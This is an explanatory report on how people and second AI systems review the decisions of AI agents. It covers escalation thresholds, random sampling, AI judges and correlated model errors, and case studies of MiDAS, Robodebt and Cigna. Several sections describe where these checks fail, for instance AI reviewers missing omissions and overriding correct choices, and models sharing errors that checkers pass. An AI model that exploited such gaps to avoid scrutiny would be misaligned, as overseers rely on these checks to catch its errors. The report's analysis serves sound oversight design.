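According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, students had up to 75 minutes to use five sources to work out a legal rule on restrictions that stay attached to goods after a sale. Half the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Everyone then answered six questions without notes or AI, and spent up to an hour writing a memo that applied the rule to a client's problem, also without AI. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the memo with Gemini.

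Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that the students who had used AI did 50% to 70% better on the first task, and still did better on the client's problem after losing access to it. This later advantage disappears when the professors control for the quality of the first memo. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the four professors, explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that AI had apparently helped the students understand the rule, and that they retained this understanding.

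The result is good news for reviewers who use AI as these students did. The students were told to read the sources, check the AI's answer against them and ask follow-up questions. A junior lawyer who only approves an agent's finished memo gets much less practice. The experiment lasted about three hours, so it could not show the effects of working this way for five years. Schwarcz says there is still no data on that and considers it a big risk. He is also wary of letting first-year students use AI too early.

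The results of the final task are more worrying for human review. Students with strong memos often made them worse with AI, although those with weak memos often improved theirs. Schwarcz guesses that the students with strong memos were tired and short of time, and accepted changes that made their wording less precise. They failed to reject bad suggestions about a text they had written an hour earlier, so a manager reviewing a contract someone else wrote may well do worse. However, some of the decline could be a statistical effect, because a student whose first memo got a luckily high mark would tend to score lower on the next one even without AI.

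### Design changes and what they cost in time

Linking each answer to its source is the most promising change, because in the Los Angeles trial it improved accuracy and saved time. For the written-off balance, students with the Default Assistant made 62% fewer errors in 30% less time. The gains were largest where reviewers would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact. Worledge and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, whereas AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Reviewers apparently gain more from being directed to the original text than from reading a summary of it. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) found that Vincent AI, a tool that draws its answers from legal sources,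 did not increase the number of hallucinations in law students' work.

Reviewers save time only if they have little to correct. Errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts can leave doctors with more editing, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). In simulations described in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note.

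Students who followed the checklist without AI took about 5.8 minutes per case, compared with the four minutes that the court's attorneys spend. Over 30,000 requests a year, that would add roughly 900 hours of work. With the Default Assistant, the students followed the same checklist in 4.3 minutes, which would add fewer than 150 hours. Experienced attorneys might be quicker with or without the assistant.

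Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the AI's answers and another correct the ones they reject, so that nobody can avoid work by approving an answer. In their experiment, reviewers who did not have to supply a correction caught more errors but also rejected more correct answers. Dividing the work this way therefore makes sense for sanctions checks, where a missed error can be disastrous, but less so for small invoices. It also requires two people to read every rejected case.

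A company can also plant wrong answers among the agent's real ones, and stop any the reviewer misses before they take effect. In a survey of 380 Indian law students by John and colleagues, those who had come across invented citations said they checked AI's work more often. This is weak evidence that planted errors would make reviewers more careful, since careful students are also more likely to discover invented citations. But the company could at least use planted errors to measure its catch rate, which it needs to apply the break-even rule. If the bracket manufacturer planted ten wrong answers a month, it would know its manager's catch rate to within about nine percentage points after a year. At half an hour each, the 120 extra reviews would take 60 hours of her time and cost $7,200.

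## Checking some decisions instead of all: escalation, sampling and a second AI

When the bracket manufacturer's agent is wrong 2% of the time, reviewing every price-rise request loses the company about $35 per decision, because the manager spends most of her time on answers that were already right. Review could pay for itself if she saw only the answers most likely to be wrong.

### The arithmetic of escalation

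Suppose the agent escalates 20% of its requests, and these contain 70% of its errors. In 1,000 requests it makes 20 errors, and 14 of them are among the 200 requests that the manager sees. The other invented figures stay the same. Each review costs $75 in time and delay, the manager catches half of the errors she sees, and an uncorrected error costs $5,000. She also wrongly changes 2% of the correct answers she reviews, which costs $500 each time.

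| | The 200 escalated requests | The other 800, if she reviewed them too | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Error rate | 7% | 0.75% | 2% |
| Loss that review prevents | $35,000 | $15,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of time and delay | $15,000 | $60,000 | $75,000 |
| Cost of spoiled correct answers | $1,860 | $7,940 | $9,800 |
| Net result | gain of $18,140 | loss of $52,940 | loss of $34,800 |

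Escalation therefore gains about $18 per case across all 1,000 cases. It lets through 13 of the 20 errors, because six never reach the manager and she misses seven of the other 14. Full review would let through ten. The three extra errors cost $15,000, but the company saves $60,000 in time and delay.

If p is the agent's error rate, e the share of cases it escalates and s the share of its errors that fall in those cases, then its error rate among escalated cases is s·p/e. Reviewing them saves money if that rate is above the break-even rate (3.4% in this example). If the agent escalates a fifth of cases, they must contain about 34% of its errors for review to break even. If its doubts were unrelated to its errors, the escalated cases would contain only 20% of them, and the company would lose about $7 per case.

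### When the agent is confidently wrong

Agents are sometimes confident in wrong answers. Before the main study of court-opinion passages, Demir ran a pilot that asked GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to state its confidence. When none of the offered answers was correct, the model still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Escalating every answer with confidence below 90% would have removed many of these errors, but finding that threshold requires examples with known answers.

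In some tests, no confidence threshold for escalation helps. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) looked at cases where a panel of AI judges gave a definite verdict although the evidence was mixed. The panel's confidence was above 85% in 24 of 28 such errors, so any threshold that caught them would also have escalated many correct verdicts.

The invented example, in which a fifth of the cases contain 70% of the errors, may be too optimistic for difficult legal questions. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read the facts of 200 human-rights cases and predict whether the European court had found a violation, then used a statistical rule to select which predictions could stand without review. Catching about 68% of the errors required escalating 49% of Opus's cases and 41% of GPT-5.5's. Roughly 12% to 14% of the remaining predictions were wrong.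 With error rates like these, the manufacturer should have its manager review everything.

Saka's tuned system caught 96% of errors, but only by escalating 86% of the cases, and it used a word-counting program instead of language models. Its task, predicting how a court will rule, is also harder than reading a price clause, so the manufacturer's agent may well be better at picking which of its cases to escalate.

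The company also needs enough solved cases to choose a threshold. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a system in which one model graded AI answers and passed the doubtful ones to a stronger model. A cautious rule for setting the threshold typically escalated 32% of cases when it was based on 96 solved examples, but could safely escalate only 13% when it was based on 384.

Some useful conditions for escalation don't depend on the agent's confidence. The manufacturer can escalate every invoice above $50,000, every contract with an unfamiliar clause and every case with a missing document. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) tested the last of these conditions on a benchmark of 23,000 credit-compliance cases from seven Latin American jurisdictions. In 3,582 of the cases, a source needed for the decision had not responded, so the right answer was to escalate. A system that took no account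 of missing responses decided 55.1% of these cases anyway, compared with 6.5% for a version with an added judging layer.

Norm Ai (2025), a company that makes regulatory AI, proposes having a supervising agent send a lawyer any question outside the main agent's area of law. The company gives no figures on how well this works.

### A simulated test in e-discovery

A party to an American lawsuit must hand over relevant documents but may withhold privileged ones, such as confidential advice from its lawyers. If it hands over a privileged one by mistake, it may lose the right to keep the contents secret, which lawyers call waiving privilege.

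Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues at Google (2026) simulated this problem in *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery*, using 5,000 synthetic documents that two attorneys labelled as privileged or not. An agent based on GPT-4o classified each document ten times and escalated it to an attorney if its answers varied too much. The researchers tried three thresholds for escalation.

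| Share of documents sent to an attorney | Privileged documents wrongly cleared for release, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 83 |
| 12.4% | 51 |
| 23.7% | 32 |
| 47.9% | 17 |
| All | 4 |

Sending under a quarter of the documents to attorneys cut the risk of waiving privilege by 61%. Escalation is worthwhile because early reviews prevent more mistakes than later ones. Reviewing the first eighth of the documents prevented 32 mistakes per 1,000, while reviewing the last half prevented only 13.

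The risk at 23.7% is eight times as high as that of full review, though the paper describes the two as comparable. Whether that is acceptable depends on what is in the documents. If one of them contains the company's legal strategy, its lawyers will probably want to read them all.

The figures are only illustrative. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic documents may lack the jargon, odd attachments and long email chains that make real privilege decisions hard. They also added several automatic checks to the agent without measuring each one's effect, so escalation may not account for all of the improvement. The results for the agent working alone are also puzzling. Its reported recall was 0.74, which would normally mean that it missed 26% of the privileged documents, yet the paper reports that only 8.3% were wrongly cleared.

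### What a random sample can find

The manager sees only the cases that the agent escalates, so someone has to check a random sample of the rest to estimate how many errors they contain.

If an error affects 1% of decisions, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one instance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the auditor recognises only half of the errors she looks at, her chance of finding at least one falls to about 78%.

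Suppose the manufacturer's agent decides 10,000 requests a year and misreads a standard clause that appears in 100 of them. Checking 300 decisions takes the manager 150 hours and costs $18,000, compared with $600,000 for checking them all. She needs to find only one of these errors, because the company can then search its contracts for the same clause, correct the agent and ask all the affected suppliers for credit notes.

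Spreading the checks over the year is better than doing them all at the end. At 25 checks a month, an error that affects 1% of decisions takes about four months on average to appear in the sample. The company should check more often after it changes the model or its standard contracts, because the earlier results came from a different system.

Sampling is much less effective if each of the 100 errors has a different cause. The sample would include about three of them, and correcting those would leave the other 97. The company could still use the sample to estimate the error rate. If the manager finds three errors in 300 decisions, the true rate is probably between 0.2% and 2.9%. That is below the 3.4% at which full review becomes worthwhile, so the company would have good reason not to review everything.

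Sampling is a poor way to catch rare, expensive errors. If the agent wrongly ends one contract in every 1,000 it considers, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including such an error. Even then, the manager would find the error only after the supplier had received the notice and perhaps sold its capacity to someone else. A company that ends a dozen major contracts a year can have a person approve each termination first.

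### The precedent of technology-assisted review

American courts have accepted sampling in place of complete human review for more than a decade. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant to a lawsuit, and software uses these labels to classify or rank the rest. The lawyers then check a random sample to estimate recall, the share of relevant documents that the process found. They can also estimate precision, the share of selected documents that are relevant.

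The early evidence came from comparisons with human reviewers. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, analysed a 2009 public competition in searching legal documents. Two teams that used software got better results than the official human assessors could have achieved by reading all 569,034 emails in the collection.

Human review was also a weak standard for comparison. In a 2010 study, two teams of reviewers re-examined documents that other lawyers had already reviewed for the US Department of Justice. Of the documents that either the original lawyers or a given team considered relevant, only about 16% were considered relevant by both.

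In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a lawsuit by five women against an advertising company, the federal magistrate judge Andrew Peck accepted computer-assisted review of documents "in appropriate cases". This appears to have been the first such ruling. According to *federal judge approves predictive coding technology for ediscovery*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, he relied on the parties' agreement to use the method, the huge number of documents, the weakness of the alternatives, the cost and the openness of the proposed process. The plaintiffs objected to his orders, but a district judge upheld them that April, according to *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*. In 2015, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, Peck wrote that courts would allow the method whenever the party producing the documents wanted it.

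The precedent is narrower than it may look. The courts mainly accepted that nobody has to read most of the documents the software rejected. Lawyers often still read the documents it selected before handing them over. The other side could also question the software's method, whereas a supplier or bank customer usually knows nothing about how an agent reached its decision.

A recent comparison shows how much a human check can change the result. The law firm Redgrave reported that a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents in a set of 45,004, compared with 64% for an older machine-learning tool. But Cormack and Grossman (2026) point out in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* that the older tool's figure counts only documents that junior lawyers had also approved, and these lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that a senior expert considered relevant.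 If they had also checked the documents the AI selected, the AI's figure would have fallen to 59.5%.

The expert may sometimes have been wrong. In an earlier study cited by Cormack and Grossman, one archivist reviewed the same documents twice, and his two selections overlapped by only 60% to 81%. An audit of the agent's decisions therefore partly measures whether the agent agrees with the auditor. This matters most for vague standards such as "reasonable notice".

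Williams objects that lawyers can't validate AI-written documents this way, because the documents don't come from a fixed set that lawyers could sample. Finding one legal memo sound gives lawyers no evidence about the next one.

A firm that produces 1,000 memos on similar questions can have lawyers redo a random 100 of them to estimate how often the agent misses an authority. The sample can't show whether any particular memo outside it cites the controlling case. Sampling works even better for the manufacturer, because its 10,000 price-rise decisions are a fixed set with mostly yes-or-no answers.

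### A second AI as the reviewer

A company could have another AI check every decision for far less than the manager costs, but AI checkers are weak at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges transcripts of medical consultations, each with a pair of notes that were identical except for an error in one. When the error was something added or altered, the judges scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the design and counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

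Rewording the instructions or having the AI judge vote eight times made little difference. Results improved much more when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. But the best version still caught only 37% of the notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues gave most of their judges little room to reason, so stronger set-ups might do better.

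The manufacturer can use the same method. The second AI should list every document in the supplier's file and every term that affects the price, then check that the answer deals with each. Just asking it whether the answer has missed anything will probably achieve little. The list would include the amendment capping increases at 2%, provided the amendment is in the file.

### When one AI may overrule another

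An AI reviewer can also spoil correct decisions. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) gave one model seven options and had it rule out any that broke a fixed requirement, such as a budget limit, then choose the best of the rest. A second model reviewed the choice. When the reviewer's recommendation automatically became the final decision, it replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones in the first set of tasks. This happened with both models Ali tested.

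Ali then let the reviewer change a choice only if it showed that the choice broke the requirement and the replacement did not. A simple program checked this evidence against the data. Under this rule the reviewer spoiled no correct choices, and in the first set of tasks it still repaired as many violations as before. But it could no longer improve a choice that met the requirement but was not the best available. In a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects, the rule blocked improvements in 51% of such cases for one model and 88% for the other.

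Offering the reviewer the option to keep the original choice was not a reliable alternative. With that option, one model kept all 48 correct choices, while the other replaced all 48. Neither escalated a case, although the instructions allowed it. Both models are small, the tasks are artificial, and each reviewed choices from its own kind of model, so the results are probably a poor guide to the best current systems.

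The evidence rule would suit the manufacturer's price clauses. The second AI could block a payment only by quoting the clause the payment breaks. Ordinary software could then confirm that the quotation is in the signed contract and that the increase exceeds the cap. If the second AI objects without such evidence, the case could go to the manager. The rule would help little in deciding whether a breach is "material", because no program can check that.

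Yadav and Gurugubelli used a similar restriction when they had several AI agents debate which clauses each of 120 contracts contained. The agents could add a clause only if a separate check of the contract and the debate both supported it, and they couldn't delete one that the check had found. The number of reported clauses that didn't exist fell by 45%.

### Errors that models share

A second AI helps only when it is right about something the first got wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the 84 wrong verdicts in which the model Jev was most confident, on tasks such as grading essays and chatbot replies. Three models from other companies gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing the cases Jev was unsure about to one of these models cut costs but raised accuracy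 by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that a panel of k models is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost always. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, and the models are now old, but a company should still be wary of treating agreement between models as proof.

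Disagreement is more useful because the manager can use it to choose which cases to read. Suppose a second agent decides the same 1,000 price-rise requests and also gets 20 wrong. If the two agents' errors are independent, they disagree on about 39 requests, which include nearly all of the first agent's errors. If the manager reviews only those 39, the gain is about $46 per case decided, before the cost of running the second agent. If the second agent repeats 15 of the first one's 20 errors, they disagree on only ten requests and the gain falls to about $12. That is still worth having, but the agents agree on 15 wrong decisions, which the manager won't review.

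Choosing a second model from a different developer should help a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate weaker models, especially those from their own developer, because they mark shared mistakes as correct. But the two agents may also work from the same information. If neither has the amendment, both will approve the 4% increase, reasoning soundly from the same incomplete information. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) concludes that when models share an error that is consistent with everything else they report, a checker has no contradiction to find.

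This also limits how far a company can automate its audits. If the second AI grades the sample of 300 decisions, it will pass the errors it shares with the first, and the company will underestimate its error rate. AI grading can also differ from human grading for other reasons. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports a test based on the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, in which an AI's marks for written legal decisions diverged substantially from those of human examiners. The manufacturer could have its manager grade 100 of the 300 decisions from the full supplier file, before she sees the second AI's verdicts. It could then use the differences between her grades and the AI's to correct the estimated error rate for the other 200.

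## What happened where decisions were automated at scale

Trials of human reviewers last an afternoon, and nobody in them loses money when a reviewer misses a mistake. Court records and official inquiries cover much longer periods and far more people. The two best-documented systems, MiDAS in Michigan and Robodebt in Australia, followed fixed rules and did not use language models. Their error rates therefore don't tell us how accurate an agent is in 2026, but both cases are good evidence of what can happen when nobody has to approve a decision.

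### Fraud by default in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. Under state law, fraud means that the claimant was overpaid because of an intentional false statement or omission. The *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how the software made these decisions.

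MiDAS compared benefit claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer had not broken the wages down by week, the software spread them evenly over 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. The software would record her as earning about $462 in every week, so she would seem to have hidden earnings the whole time she was on benefits.

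The software then sent her a questionnaire about whether she had intentionally given false information and why she thought she was entitled to benefits. If she didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it marked her as having lied on purpose. It did the same if she ticked "I needed the money", even if she had also denied giving false information.

Many people say they never saw the questionnaire. Because the software went back six years, questionnaires also went to people who had long stopped receiving benefits, sometimes at old addresses. People who had chosen email got a generic notice that didn't mention fraud. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, plus 1% interest a month, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. One plaintiff who had not replied got a bill for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. She said she hadn't known about the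 questionnaire, although someone had opened her online account 22 times before the agency found fraud. The agency later reversed the finding.

Staff could carry out any stage except generating the questionnaire, but when they decided a case, they used the same logic trees as the software. The plaintiffs first alleged that people hardly ever reviewed these decisions, then dropped that claim and argued that the review was cursory. Even with the records, it can be hard to tell whether a person decided a case. The log for one man's cases shows that the software closed them about four hours after an employee opened them, yet another employee swore that she had decided them herself.

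The agency eventually re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that examiners reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had referred to an investigator. In total, they reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. The Associated Press (2017) reported an error rate of 93%, which people still often quote, but it came from an earlier, partial review.

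Some people who won reversals had not been entitled to the money. In most of these cases the claimant had received too much but had not intended to commit fraud. The number of automatic decisions is also uncertain. The district court cites an agency estimate that only about 14.8% of the findings potentially came from automatic adjudication, but 40,195 out of 62,784 is 64%. The agency probably used different definitions, because a person could handle one stage of a case and the software the rest.

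Claimants sued in April 2015, and the Unemployment Insurance Agency turned off automatic fraud decisions that August. The US Department of Labor then found that the agency had been inferring claimants' intent without any staff member assessing it, and has since issued guidance against automatic decisions without human review. In early 2017 the agency settled the lawsuit and agreed to keep its new practices, according to its announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Refunds came to more than $20.8 million.

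It took until January 2024 for a state court to approve a $20 million settlement in a separate lawsuit over the seized money (Michigan Attorney General, 2024, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*). Only people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015 could take part, according to Legal News. More than 3,000 people share the settlement (WXYZ, *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*), an average of at most about $6,700 each before any legal fees.

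### Robodebt

Australia's government made a similar mistake by averaging income over whole years. Its Robodebt scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it equally among the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). If the average was higher, the agency asked the person to prove it wrong. Anyone who couldn't do so received a demand for repayment. Some demands went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people needed payslips more than five years old.

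The method works for someone who earns the same amount all year. But a student who works full time for six months and then claims benefits while studying will seem to have earned half that wage in every fortnight of study.

Before Robodebt, staff used averaging only in limited circumstances, and often with the recipient's agreement that the figure was right, according to a passage of the royal commission's report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces. Under Robodebt, averaging was automatic unless the person supplied other information that the agency accepted. The predicted savings depended on moving the process online and removing staff from it as far as possible. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a barnoldlaw blog post with extracts from the report, puts the earlier workload of compliance officers at about 20,000 files a year. By late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000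 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

Robodebt had a manual phase in 2015, an online phase from 2016 and later versions with more staff involvement, according to BTW Media, which warns that people often confuse the opening letters with debt notices. The royal commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people applies to the online phase (quoted in AIhub, *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023).

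Nobody seems to have published an error rate for Australia comparable to Michigan's. The Australian government admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaged tax data, so in that sense every one of them was wrong. The Federal Court of Australia, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), put these debts at A$1.763 billion or more, asserted against about 433,000 people. Some of these people may have received too much, but averaging could not show which ones.

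Before the scheme started, government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. After an outcry in late 2016, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another misled colleagues who were preparing the 2015 proposal. It cleared four other people.

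Appeals didn't stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that many tribunal decisions had rejected income averaging. The agency kept using it until the Solicitor-General, the government's top legal adviser, found aspects of it unlawful in September 2019. The government later cancelled the debts and promised to repay what it had collected. A court set aside the original class settlement after the royal commission found new evidence. The Federal Court of Australia gave judgment on a new settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* in June 2026.

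### What a reviewer could have changed

In Michigan, examiners reversed 44% of findings when an investigator had been involved, compared with 85% when none had. The comparison was not controlled. The cases that went to investigators may have had stronger evidence from the start. Examiners also automatically reversed every finding that rested only on a missing reply, and such findings were probably more common among the software's own decisions. Even so, a 44% reversal rate is poor for a process with people in it.

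The agency gave reasons for the reversals partway through its review, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By then it had reversed 47.5% of the 14,454 cases with some staff involvement that it had reviewed.

| Why the agency reversed the finding | Share of reversals | Per 100 cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| It had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | 34 |
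| It contacted the claimant and learned something new | 15% | 7 |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% | 4 |
| There was no overpayment | 5% | 2 |
| A judge had sent the case back | 0.5% | Under 1 |

Most of the harm in these cases came from the averaging rule, and a reviewer who applied it faithfully would have made the same 34 mistakes. Avoiding another seven would have required reaching the claimant, and avoiding four more would have required waiting for information. Only the two cases with no overpayment look like errors that a more careful reading of the file might have caught. The table leaves out any errors that staff stopped at the time, so it doesn't show the full value of their work. But it suggests that having another person approve the same file would have prevented few of these errors.

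The software's own decisions were different, because many of them depended on the claimant's intent. MiDAS could not distinguish a lie from a misunderstanding. Neither could an employee who followed its logic trees, but an employee free to ask the claimant what had happened could have done so. One of the state's contractors had recommended automation partly because staff thought fraud findings were too harsh on claimants and were reluctant to make them. Given how many findings the agency later withdrew, that reluctance was probably preventing many errors.

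Sometimes a glance should have been enough. According to one notice, a claimant had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks, which is what averaged wages look like. A reviewer who knew how the software worked would have asked the employer for the weekly figures. (The claimant later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so the notice doesn't show that she was innocent.)

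Human staff would also have limited Robodebt by slowing it down. At 20,000 files a year, they would have needed more than 21 years to apply the unlawful rule to 433,000 people. Reviewing 20,000 notices a week for half an hour each would have required around 270 full-time employees and eliminated much of the saving that justified the scheme. This protection is crude because it delays correct decisions as much as wrong ones.

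The easiest way to prevent Robodebt was to have lawyers check the rule once, before anyone used it. Lawyers did check it, but officials went ahead despite their advice. Someone reviewing individual cases would have had less power to object than those lawyers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that officials who send a proposal to ministers attach any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation. For automated decisions, it recommended a clear way to seek review, a plain explanation, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and a body with the power to audit. Neither of its two recommendations on automation would require a person to approve each decision.

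In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the report's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". That is a fair description of the online phase, when debts went out unchecked. But human review would have failed as a remedy unless the reviewer had been free to reject the income averaging.

An AI agent would differ from both systems in what it could read and in how people could find its errors. Unlike MiDAS, it could read a claimant's explanation and a stack of payslips, and it might notice that wages were identical for 13 weeks. But anyone who read MiDAS's specifications could see that the answer "I needed the money" led to a finding of fraud. If an agent regularly misread a clause, no specification would show it, and an outside expert would have to find the pattern in its decisions.

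### A doctor's signature every 1.2 seconds

Cigna, an American health insurer, uses software to flag claims and has its own doctors sign the denials. According to Medical Economics, the software, PxDx, flags claims in which the diagnosis doesn't match the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for that condition. Patients who sued the company allege that the doctors rejected claims in bulk without opening patients' files. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), which relies on reporting by the news organisation ProPublica, says that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

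If those figures are right, the doctors spent about 100 hours in total. The same work would have taken 20,000 hours at four minutes per file, the time Los Angeles court staff have for debt cases.

A Cigna spokesperson told Becker's, a trade publication, that the press had "grossly mischaracterized" PxDx and that it is a simple tool to speed up payments to doctors (Becker's, *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*). The time spent on each claim doesn't show that the denials were wrong, since a doctor may have nothing to add if a plan plainly excludes a test for a given diagnosis. Cigna has apparently published no error rate, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 300,000 patients should have had their claims paid.

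In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case against Cigna go ahead. Three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing on some counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. The surviving claims include unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in the members' interests. The judge allowed them because Cigna's terms require a human doctor to evaluate whether care is needed, according to Courthouse News's *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Cigna's legal trouble therefore comes largely from promising a review that the plaintiffs say never really happened. An insurer that had told its members that software made the first decision might have been easier to defend in court, and its members would at least have known that no doctor had looked at their case.

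Laws requiring review had not prevented any of this. Many states already required insurers to review medical records before rejecting a claim on medical grounds, according to Medical Economics. California has since gone further with Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025 and allows only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to decide medical necessity. Regulators enforcing such a law need to check how long the doctors take and whether they open the records, because a signed denial shows neither.

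Cigna also had less reason than most companies to find its own mistakes. If a patient doesn't appeal a mistaken denial, the insurer keeps the money. ProPublica reported, according to Becker's, that this might save Cigna millions of dollars a year. In the break-even rule, the company's loss from such an error is negative, which means it gains from the error.

### Agents that close money-laundering alerts

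Banks' monitoring software produces large numbers of alerts about possible money laundering or sanctions breaches, and most turn out to be harmless. Several companies now sell agents to handle these alerts. Taktile says its agents close low-risk false positives without human approval and document their reasons, while high-risk alerts go to an analyst, who approves the outcome and can question an AI assistant about the case.

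The published results are mostly about workload. PYMNTS reports in *Revolut's AI Outperforms Human Reviewers at Detecting Financial Crime* that early testers of an agent from Nasdaq Verafin cut the work of reviewing sanctions alerts by more than 80% and moved their investigators to riskier cases. HSBC said a Google detection model reduced false positives by 60% and found two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity as its previous model. That improvement is impressive, but it is over earlier software, and finding suspicious activity is a different task from deciding which alerts to close.

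Closing alerts quickly helps customers like the florist, whose account stays open if an agent sees in seconds that she isn't the person on the list. The danger is that an agent will close alerts it shouldn't. Taktile assumes in its description that a closed alert was a false positive, but the agent has to decide whether it was one.

Suppose an agent closes 80,000 alerts a year and one in 1,000 is a true match. Eighty prohibited payments go through, and nobody complains. An auditor who rechecked a random 300 closed alerts would probably find none of the eighty, and would need to recheck about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. At ten minutes each, rechecking 3,000 alerts takes 500 hours a year, compared with more than 13,000 for reviewing them all. A bank that has saved 80% of its review work can spare the 500 hours, and a regulator could reasonably ask to see the result.

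### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) offer an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing. It is available only for cases that began after 3 November 2025, and both parties must opt in, according to Sinnott of the law firm Gowling WLG.

People check the AI's work at two points. The parties must validate what the AI generates from their submissions before the case moves on, as Construction Owners reports in *AAA launches AI tool for construction disputes*. The AI then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A human arbitrator trained by the association reviews the draft, revises it if needed and issues the award, according to a leaflet from AAA-ICDR (2025). The leaflet advertises cost savings of more than 35%. AAA-ICDR says separately that it trained the system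 on its own construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples.

The parties are probably better than the arbitrator at catching omissions. A builder who submitted a change order will notice if the AI's account leaves it out, but the arbitrator might not. Few of the arrangements in earlier sections give the person affected a chance to correct the facts before the decision.

It is harder to judge what the arbitrator adds. AAA-ICDR doesn't seem to have published how often arbitrators change a draft, and a low rate could mean either that the drafts were excellent or that the arbitrators didn't read them closely. The association could find out by having a second arbitrator decide some of the cases without seeing the draft, then comparing the results. The arbitrator's review matters more than similar review would in court, because American judges rarely overturn an arbitration award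 for a mistake of law or fact.

### A law firm whose clients approve each step

Garfield AI recovers unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in England and Wales. In spring 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised it as the first law firm to provide services through AI. Its founder, Philip Young, told Legal Futures that the process took eight months and was "very exhaustive" (*SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*).

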